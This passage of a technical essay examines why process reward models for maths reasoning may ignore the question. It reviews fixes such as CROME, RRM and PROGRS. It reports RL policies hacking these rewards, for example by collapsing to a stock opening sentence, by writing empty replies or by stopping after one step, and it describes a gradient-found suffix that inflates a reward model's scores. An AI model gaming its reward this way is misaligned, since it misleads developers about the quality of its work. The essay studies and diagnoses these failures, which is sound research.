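Hard labels are lenient because they mark a step as good if any completion from it reaches the right answer. Suppose the question says Jeff works 8 miles away, the first step uses 3 miles, and one completion in ten corrects the error and reaches the right answer. The chance that at least one of eight independent completions succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$, so the step would be labelled good more often than not, even though it contradicts the question. A step with an arithmetic slip can be mislabelled in the same way, so this leniency doesn't specifically favour ignoring the question, but it does make the labels less reliable for training a network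 to use it.

Zhang and colleagues began with the same method for their Qwen PRMs. They collected about 500,000 questions with six to eight solutions each, sampled eight completions per step, and discarded everything after the first step labelled wrong. The resulting PRMs were poor at locating errors, so the team used ProcessBench to compare different sources of labels. The score in the table is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one.

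| Source of the step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Sampled completions, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, same Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human markers | 264,000 | 56.5 |

They then kept only the solutions for which sampling and the judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000, and a PRM trained on them did about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. The released Qwen PRMs build on this filter.

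The labels in all of these methods contain information about whether the solution fits the question. The completer works on that question, the program checks against its answer, and a judge or human marker decides whether a step is right for it. But a network may be able to predict most of the labels from the solution alone.

### How much the question lowers the loss

In the earlier example of 1,000 solutions, 800 are right, 180 contain a visible error, and 20 misread the question but are otherwise flawless. We can calculate the lowest total cross-entropy loss a network can reach, depending on which information it uses.

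| What the network uses | Total loss on 1,000 solutions |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so every solution gets 0.8 | 500 |
| The solution only | 94 |
| The solution and the question | 0 |

A reward model can get 81% of the possible improvement by reading only the solution. The other 19% requires reading the question too, and most of it comes from 20 solutions, each of which may misread its question in a different way.

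The incentive to use the question is therefore small but not zero. This loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a network that can easily learn to catch miscopied numbers should do so. This fits the large fall in the Qwen PRM's scores when Tiwari and colleagues changed the numbers in the question.

If the training data never pairs a solution with an unrelated question, the network's score for such a pair has no effect on the loss. The score could be high or low, depending on how the network generalizes. Liu and colleagues report that many reward models, especially those that output a score directly, still struggle when the subject, the difficulty or the format of the reasoning differs from their training data.

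The lack of mismatched pairs in training can't be the whole explanation, though. Ordinary preference data also pairs each response with its own prompt, yet the chat reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested gave much lower scores when the prompt was replaced with a random one. The difference may be that a worked solution contains more evidence of its own quality than a chat response does, so training on matched pairs does less to make a PRM use the question.

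The makeup of the training data and the scores under altered questions are documented, but the link between them is inferred. A developer could test it by training the same PRM twice, once with mismatched question-solution pairs and once without, and comparing how the two models' scores change when the questions are swapped.

### Why the two PRM objectives might differ

The first step of Jeff's solution is 3 + 3 = 6 miles a day. On matched training pairs, a first-error PRM will usually label such a step correctly by checking the sum. This fails only if the solver misread the question, for example by copying the distance wrongly, so the PRM can nearly meet its objective on this step without looking at the question.

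A success-probability PRM's score should depend more on the question. Correctly adding up the distances to get six miles a day is good progress if the question asks for a weekly distance, but it may not help if the question asks how long the walk takes.

This argument is strongest for the middle of a solution. At the last step, nothing is left to forecast, and a coherent solution paired with its own question is probably right. Xu et al. and Tiwari et al. both use the last step's score for Skywork, the success-probability PRM, so they measured it where the two objectives should differ least.

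The published results only partly fit the prediction. Deleting the question lowered Skywork's average score more than Qwen's, as expected, but changing the numbers lowered Qwen's more. The argument is only that a first-error PRM can mostly work without the question, so this result doesn't contradict it, but it does show that Qwen's PRM does more than check the arithmetic. Swapping the question should be the clearest test, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model reacted more strongly.

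In line with the text, Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Skywork is more sensitive to whether the solution matches the question, while Qwen detects certain local errors. Even if the text is right, they compare only one model of each kind, and the two also differ in their training data and in how their step scores are combined.

A comparison that comes much closer to isolating the effect of the objective may already be possible. Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions once by sampled completions and once with a judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. Both PRMs could be used to score solutions under swapped questions. Their published comparison covers best-of-N selection and finding errors, both with the right question present.

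### Adding wrong questions to the training data

The most direct repair is to take correct solutions, put them under other questions and label them wrong. Elazar and colleagues' test uses examples of this kind, and Xu and colleagues recommend counterfactual training for reward models without trying it. If $x'_i$ is the replacement question for solution $y_i$, the new loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}(\theta) - w \sum_{i:\, z_i = 1} \log\left(1 - r_\theta(x'_i, y_i)\right),$$

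where $w$ sets how much the added examples count. The sum leaves out any replacement question that happens to have the same answer.

Suppose a developer adds 100 such pairs to the 1,000 solutions in the example, with $w = 1$. A network that never uses the question can't distinguish these 100 from the 800 right solutions, so its lowest possible loss nearly quadruples, from 94 to 356.

But a network can avoid the whole increase by checking that the question and the solution are about the same thing. Its loss would then return to 94, and it would still miss the same 20 misreadings. Random swaps train a reward model to reject Jeff's solution when it is paired with a question about a rope, but they add no incentive to detect that a solution about eggs has dropped the condition "at least 200".

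To teach a reward model to check a solution against the question, the developer has to change one condition of the question so that the old solution becomes wrong. If every correct solution appears once with its own question and once with an edited one, half of the pairs are right and half are wrong. The best score based on the solution alone is then 0.5 for every pair, with a loss of about 0.69 per example, compared with 0.09 in the original data. Checking the topic doesn't help, because both questions share it.

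Such data takes more work to make, since somebody has to check that the answer changes. The step labels also depend on the type of PRM, and labelling every step 0 would be wrong. For a first-error PRM, the first step that conflicts with the new question is the error. For a success-probability PRM, the completer should continue from each step again under the new question, because it may still reach the correct answer after a bad start.

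### Labelling responses as tied under an irrelevant question

Preference models learn which of two responses is better, so a developer can't simply label one response as wrong. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead labels some pairs of responses as ties. Its method, CROME, is meant to stop chat reward models from relying on superficial features such as length and formatting.

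For each prompt, a language model (Gemini 2.0 Flash in the main experiments) lists the qualities that matter in a response, such as accuracy. It then rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one of these qualities, so the better response in each pair is known. The researchers also place pairs of responses under an unrelated question and label them as tied. In one example, two answers about the themes of a Renaissance comedy follow a question about RS232 and RS485, two standards for connecting electronic devices. The researchers keep only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model judged incorrectly or with low confidence.

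Let $\Delta$ be the first response's reward minus the second's, and let $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, which turns the difference into the probability that the first is better. If the first response is the preferred one, the pair adds $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ to the loss. A tied pair adds

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$.

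To see why this trains a model to use the prompt, suppose the same two responses appear once under their own prompt, where the first is better, and once under an irrelevant prompt, where they tie. A model that ignores the prompt must have the same $\Delta$ both times. Its combined loss is lowest at $\Delta = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$, where it is about 1.12. A model that uses the prompt can make $\Delta$ large in the first case and 0 in the second, which brings the combined loss close to 0.69.

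However, the tie only requires the two rewards to be equal. A model could satisfy it by giving both answers about the comedy a high reward under the question about RS232, and a swap test might then find that scores barely fall. CROME could therefore help when all the candidates answer the same question, but it doesn't ensure that a fixed cutoff rejects an answer to a different question.

Reasoning reward models don't need this workaround. If two solutions are both wrong for a question, labelling both 0 makes their scores equal and low.

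An older method, RRM (Tianqi Liu and colleagues, 2024), also adds responses from other queries to the training comparisons, according to Srivastava and colleagues, who use it as a baseline. Unlike CROME, it doesn't first identify which qualities matter for a prompt. A tie between two irrelevant responses doesn't directly train the model to check whether a response fits the prompt, but ranking a response from another query below one written for the prompt would.

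### Recovering the prompt from the response

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much of a prompt's intent a response reflects. The idea is that a faithful response should contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt.

The researchers took 20,000 prompts with four responses each. For every response, a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes text by a small number of active features) produced a list of features from the internal state of Llama 3 8B. They trained a linear decoder to predict Llama's internal representation of the prompt from the features of the response. Responses to the same prompt differ in style but should share its intent, so the decoder should learn to ignore style.

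The squared error of the prediction is the response's alignment score $s$, and a lower value is better. During reward model training, the decoder stays fixed and its errors enter the loss. If $r_c$ and $s_c$ belong to the preferred response and $r_r$ and $s_r$ to the rejected one, each pair adds

$$-\log \sigma\left((r_c - r_r) + k(s_c - s_r)\right),$$

where $k$ controls the strength of the correction. When the preferred response also has the smaller error, the second term is negative, so the model has to put more distance between the two rewards. When it has the larger error, less distance is enough. The reward model should end up with roughly the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error.

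Both papers report results on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage correct in the benchmark's reasoning category. The papers used different training data, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Ordinary training | RRM | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues, 9B model that compares two responses | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
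| Srivastava and colleagues, 9B model that scores each response | 91.2 | 94.4 | 95.7 |
| Lu and colleagues, 2B model | 66.2 | 79.5 | 71.6 |
| Lu and colleagues, 9B model | 82.9 | 91.4 | 89.9 |

All the methods beat ordinary training in this category, and RRM beat the prompt decoder at both sizes, though Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to their kind of model. But the gains don't carry over to every maths test. On the maths part of the newer RewardBench 2, CROME scored 61.8%, slightly below the 63.9% for ordinary training.

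These percentages don't show whether a model depends more on the prompt, because both candidates respond to the same prompt and a model can often find the better one by comparing only the responses. In a smaller experiment that tests this more directly, Lu and colleagues rewrote responses into two long versions, one of which drifted slightly off topic. On helpfulness prompts, the ordinary 9B reward model preferred the version that stayed on topic 50.0% of the time, no better than chance. Training with the decoder's signal raised this to 64.2%.

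The main weakness for mathematics is that a response can restate a prompt without solving it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their score may favour responses that are on topic but factually wrong. Their own test shows that the decoder is a poor guide to correctness. It picked the original response over a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7% of cases, but picked the preferred response over the rejected one in only 48.7%, and in 47% for maths. They interpret this as evidence that the signal is separate from human preferences. A reasoning reward model using this signal could therefore give the same score to solutions ending in 30 miles and 11 miles, as long as both describe Jeff's walk.

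The method might even fail to make the reward model use the prompt. During training, the error $s$ always compares a response with its own prompt, so the reward model could approximate $s$ from the response alone, for example from how thoroughly the response restates some problem. A thorough restatement would then earn a higher reward under any prompt. Whether this happens is an open question, but the method doesn't add the mismatched pairs of prompts and responses that would prevent it.

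### Training on wrong steps with correct arithmetic

CROME, RRM and the prompt decoder were developed for chat preference models. In *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a related fix on a PRM for mathematical and scientific reasoning, targeting steps where the calculation is correct but the quantity or principle used is wrong for the problem.

In Jeff's case, such a step would be 3 × 5 = 15 miles a week. The multiplication and units are right, so a reader can find the mistake only by checking the question, where Jeff walks there and back.

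Their system divides the checking between a program and a PRM. A small language model first extracts a list of the known quantities from the question. Each step of the solution must then name an operation and refer to quantities from this list or from earlier steps. The program recomputes the result, checks the units and rejects any step that fails. The PRM scores only the steps that pass.

To train the PRM, the researchers start from a correct step and have GPT-5.2 propose a change that fits the format but not the problem. It may replace a formula with another from the same field, or swap a quantity for one with the same unit, such as the initial velocity for the final velocity. A solver then recalculates the result so that the faulty step passes the program's checks. The training set has 140,000 correct steps and 140,000 faulty ones. With $s^+$ for the correct step and $s^-$ for the faulty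 one, the loss for a pair is

$$\max\left(0,\; 0.5 - \left(R(s^+) - R(s^-)\right)\right),$$

so it reaches 0 once the correct step scores at least 0.5 higher.

A PRM can't tell the right step from the faulty one in these pairs by checking the arithmetic, which removes the easiest way to do well without the question. It may still manage without the question, because the faulty step may clash with earlier steps or use a formula that is less common in problems of that kind. Training would push the PRM hardest to use the question if it showed the same step under two questions, one that makes the step right and one that makes it wrong. These pairs instead show two different steps under one question.

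The program may do more than the PRM to ensure that a solution matches its question. If Jeff works 8 miles away in the question, the list of quantities doesn't include 3 miles, so a step that uses 3 miles has nothing to refer to and should fail before it reaches the PRM. A solution about Jeff should fail in the same way if the question is about a rope. This protection depends on the extraction, which captured all the starting quantities in 95.2% of the validation cases. It also covers only what the system records as a quantity, so a program that checks units won't detect that a solution ignores "there and back".

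### Verifiers that reason before scoring

Some newer reward models, such as ThinkPRM from April 2025, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu and colleagues conclude from direct comparisons that in some reasoning tasks these models typically beat step classifiers built on the same language model, especially at selecting solutions. They also find that a language model's reasoning ability is closely related to how well it judges solutions, particularly in mathematics and coding. The main drawback is that writing a critique takes much longer than producing a single number.

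These models may use the question more, because a verifier that can solve the problem can work out that Jeff walks 112 miles and compare this with the solution's 30. It can do this without having seen a mismatched pair in training. This remains a guess without a deletion or swap test on such a model. Better selection isn't evidence that a verifier uses the question more, since it can also come from catching more of the errors that are visible in the solution.

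Fine-tuning could also weaken the habit. If developers train a verifier on matched pairs and keep the critiques that reach the right verdict, a critique that only checks the arithmetic will usually be kept. In the example above, it would be right for 980 of the 1,000 solutions. Developers could instead require the verifier to answer the question before it reads the solution. Each verdict would then take more computation, and the verifier would still be unreliable on questions it can't solve.

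## What a policy learns when it is trained on such a score

In best-of-N selection, a reward model's mistake does harm only if it affects one of the few solutions the solver has written, and nearly all of those attempt the question. Reinforcement learning has no such limit because it can reward the policy (the language model being trained) for text that answers no question.

Suppose a policy writes some empty phrase instead of a solution once in 10,000 attempts. A developer who picks the best of 16 solutions will see the phrase for about one question in 600. A policy writes far more solutions during training. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the policies wrote eight solutions to each of 64 questions at every training step, or 512 in all, so the phrase would come up about once in 20 steps. If the phrase scores higher than the other solutions to the same question, the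 policy becomes more likely to write it again, and the phrase may soon stop being rare.

This would be reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it should measure doesn't. It takes several forms under process reward models. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) describes nonsensical text and unnecessary steps, and *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) describes very repetitive text.

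### How GRPO uses the scores

Tiwari and colleagues trained policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of solutions, and each solution gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training then makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

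Dividing by the group's standard deviation can turn a tiny difference in score into a large advantage. If seven solutions score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, the last has an advantage of about 2.6. It would have the same advantage if the seven had scored 0.10 and it had scored 0.90. A bias too small to notice in a plot of scores can therefore steer training when the solutions in a group otherwise score about the same.

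### One sentence for every problem

The policy in these runs was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model. It trained on problems from the 2024 AIME, and the PRM's score was its only reward.

With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had collapsed to a single output: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

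This works because, with Qwen's PRM, a solution's score is the lowest of its step scores. The sentence is a single step that makes no mathematical claim, so it can't be wrong, whatever the question. Adding a second step could lower the score but never raise it. A real attempt at an AIME problem has many steps, and a weak policy will usually get at least one of them wrong.

Even a flawless first-error PRM would give the sentence a score near 1, because the sentence contains no error. As a solution, it should score 0, because it gives no answer. These two standards rarely conflict when a developer ranks finished solutions, but they can conflict during training, because the policy can stop before it reaches an answer.

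A policy trained with GRPO cannot recover from such a collapse, because when every solution in a group is the same sentence, all the scores are equal and every advantage is 0.

Cheng and colleagues had seen similar collapses a year earlier with their own PRM. Their policies ended up writing "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The researchers attribute this to the PRM processing text from left to right, so a step's score can't depend on whether anything follows it.

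### High scores for wrong answers

When Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model supplied the reward, the policy's average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%.

This is a clearer failure of the reward model than the collapse under Qwen's PRM. Skywork's last score is supposed to be the probability that the solution is right, so its average over many solutions should match the share that are right. In this run, the average exceeded that share by more than 0.7.

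Tiwari and colleagues then tested how much of the gain came from wording. They rephrased the trained policy's solutions to 2025 AIME problems, which it hadn't trained on, without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 problems | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training | 0.641 |
| Policy after training, solutions rephrased | 0.472 |

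Training raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 0.169 of that:

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

Tiwari and colleagues attribute this 43% to style. They don't report rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions for comparison, so some of the drop could be an ordinary effect of rephrasing. That effect is probably small, since rephrasing lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average in their static tests. Subtracting 0.02 from the drop would reduce the share to about 38%.

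The remaining 57% is called the content component, but nothing shows that it reflects better reasoning. A rephrased solution can keep its length, layout and confident final answer, and the policy could have learned to produce any of these. The policy's accuracy on the training problems makes a large improvement in reasoning unlikely.

### A weak policy on hard problems

These runs are close to a worst case. If each attempt has a 3% chance of being correct, a group of eight contains no correct solution 78% of the time. GRPO then reinforces whichever wrong solutions score best, and there is no outcome reward (a reward for a correct final answer) to counteract this. Tiwari and colleagues don't report their GRPO settings or how many times they repeated each run, so it is hard to say how reliably the collapse would recur.

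PRM scores can be useful for training when the policy has a reasonable chance of solving the problems. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on medium and hard MATH problems with only a PRM's scores as the reward. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3% at the best checkpoint. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model improved from 33.5% to 40.3%, so the policy's small size alone doesn't explain the failure on AIME.

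How training uses the step scores also matters. In Cheng and colleagues' successful runs, each solution step was credited with roughly the lowest score still to come. When they used the sum of the later scores instead, training collapsed by training step 25. Even with the lowest-score method, the 7-billion-parameter policy began hacking the reward at training step 270, and a developer needs some correct answers to the problems to know when to stop training.

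The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to include the right answers to a few problems during training. When Cheng and colleagues added an outcome reward for a tenth of the problems, training was more stable and average accuracy reached 53.3%. But *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, which builds on their code, reports that the same addition didn't reliably delay hacking. In one run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, hacking began earlier with the outcome reward than without it.

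### Unfinished answers and ignored questions

A policy can hack a reward while still responding to the question. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares two process reward models (PRMs) as rewards for the same 7-billion-parameter policy. With a PRM trained on labels of each solution's first error, the policy wrote empty or nearly empty replies after about 30 training steps. With a PRM trained without such labels, hacking began at around training step 100, and the policy then wrote one correct step towards solving the problem and stopped.

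One problem asks for the sum of the values of $n$ for which $|2n - 7| = 3$. The policy wrote that this gives two cases, $2n - 7 = 3$ and $2n - 7 = -3$, stopped there, and received a reward of 0.99. These steps fit the question and would be wrong for most others. A PRM could therefore check every step against the question and still reward a policy for not finishing.

A fixed opening sentence also doesn't prove that the reward model scored solutions without seeing the question. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) saw a policy collapse to similar phrases under a judge that received both the question and the right answer. Removing the question from the judge's prompt reduced the problem.

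The collapse under Qwen's PRM is therefore mainly evidence about the effects of rewarding the absence of errors. The Skywork run shows that the score can be badly wrong, but it doesn't show whether the reward model missed errors visible in the solutions or failed to compare the solutions with the questions. The rephrasing test can't distinguish these two explanations, because it kept each solution paired with its own question.

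In another experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used the gradients of Skywork's 1.5B model to search for a 100-token string that would raise its score when added to the end of wrong solutions to eight AIME 2024 problems. When they added the same string to solutions to eight AIME 2025 problems, the average score rose from 0.305 to 0.924. A fixed string can't contain the answers to eight new problems, so this model's score can come close to 1 for reasons unrelated to the question.

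The attack barely worked on the 7B Skywork model, where the average rose from 0.320 to 0.377, and it lowered the scores from Qwen's PRM. The attack also searched directly for weaknesses, using information that a policy in ordinary training doesn't have.

To measure how much the question matters in training, researchers could train the same policy again with the question deleted from the PRM's input. If the reward rose as quickly and the policy wrote the same kind of text, the question would have contributed little. With less compute, they could pair the Skywork policy's high-scoring solutions with different questions and see whether the scores stay high. Tiwari and colleagues report neither test.

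### Centring the scores of wrong solutions

In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati accept that a PRM will give high scores to some wrong solutions, and they change how training uses those scores. Their method, PROGRS, turns an outcome reward (1 for a right final answer, 0 for a wrong one) into a GRPO advantage and adds a bonus based on the PRM's score.

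Let $S_i$ be the process score of solution $i$, and let $\mu$ be the average process score of the wrong solutions in its group. The bonus uses

$$\tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if solution } i \text{ is right,} \\ S_i - \mu & \text{if solution } i \text{ is wrong,} \end{cases}$$

and the final advantage is

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda \tilde{S}_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. Within each group, the bonuses for wrong solutions add up to 0. This is outcome-conditioned centring.

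In the paper's example, the policy has to maximize an expression with four variables. It assumes the variables are all equal and answers 3/4, but the right answer is $(1 + \sqrt{5})/4$, or about 0.81. The reasoning looks orderly, and its process score is 0.736. Centring subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions to this problem, 0.643, which leaves 0.093 as the score used for the bonus.

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest level of MATH problems, with eight solutions per question. PROGRS also lowers the process score when the step scores fluctuate sharply, which the paper calls a coherence penalty. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

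| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 68.4 | 31.3 | 14.6 | 48.8 |
| PROGRS | 74.9 | 35.1 | 22.1 | 59.0 |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 54.0 |
| PROGRS without the fluctuation penalty | 71.8 | 33.5 | 20.2 | 50.5 |

Without centring, the PRM's scores gave no benefit over the outcome reward alone on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, though they still helped on the other two benchmarks. The full method, PROGRS, gave less consistent results with a 7-billion-parameter policy. It scored 81.5% on MATH-500, compared with 77.3% for an outcome-only baseline, but only 57.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 66.0% for the same baseline.

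The paper argues that centring reduces noise without changing the average direction of training. This is doubtful. The argument relies on a standard identity: the average of $\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ over all the solutions a policy writes is 0. (Here $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)$ is the policy's probability of writing $y$, and $\nabla_\phi$ gives the direction in which to adjust the policy's numbers $\phi$ to increase what follows it.) But centring applies only to the wrong solutions. For a group of $K$ solutions, the average is then

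$$E\left[\sum_{i \text{ wrong}} \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y_i \mid x)\right] = K\, \nabla_\phi P(\text{wrong} \mid x),$$

which is generally not 0. It points towards a policy that is wrong more often. Rewarding every wrong solution by the same amount pushes the policy in that direction, and centring removes the push. This is a better reason to use centring than noise reduction, and it fits the drop in accuracy without it.

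PROGRS limits the damage from a faulty score but doesn't correct the score. The PRM stays frozen, and centring subtracts the same number from the score of every wrong solution in a group, which leaves their order unchanged. A tidy solution based on a misreading of the question can therefore still score higher than a clumsier wrong one based on a correct reading. Agrawal's method, PRISM, instead retrains the PRM on wrong steps that it had scored highly.

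The protection is weakest when every solution in a group is wrong, because the outcome advantages are then all 0 and only the PRM's ranking affects training. Suppose one of eight solutions is the empty sentence, which scores 1.0, and the other seven are failed attempts that score 0.2 each. The group's average is 0.3, so the sentence gets a centred score of 0.7 and each attempt gets −0.1. The policy would still learn to write the sentence. If it solves only 3% of its problems, most groups would contain no correct solution.
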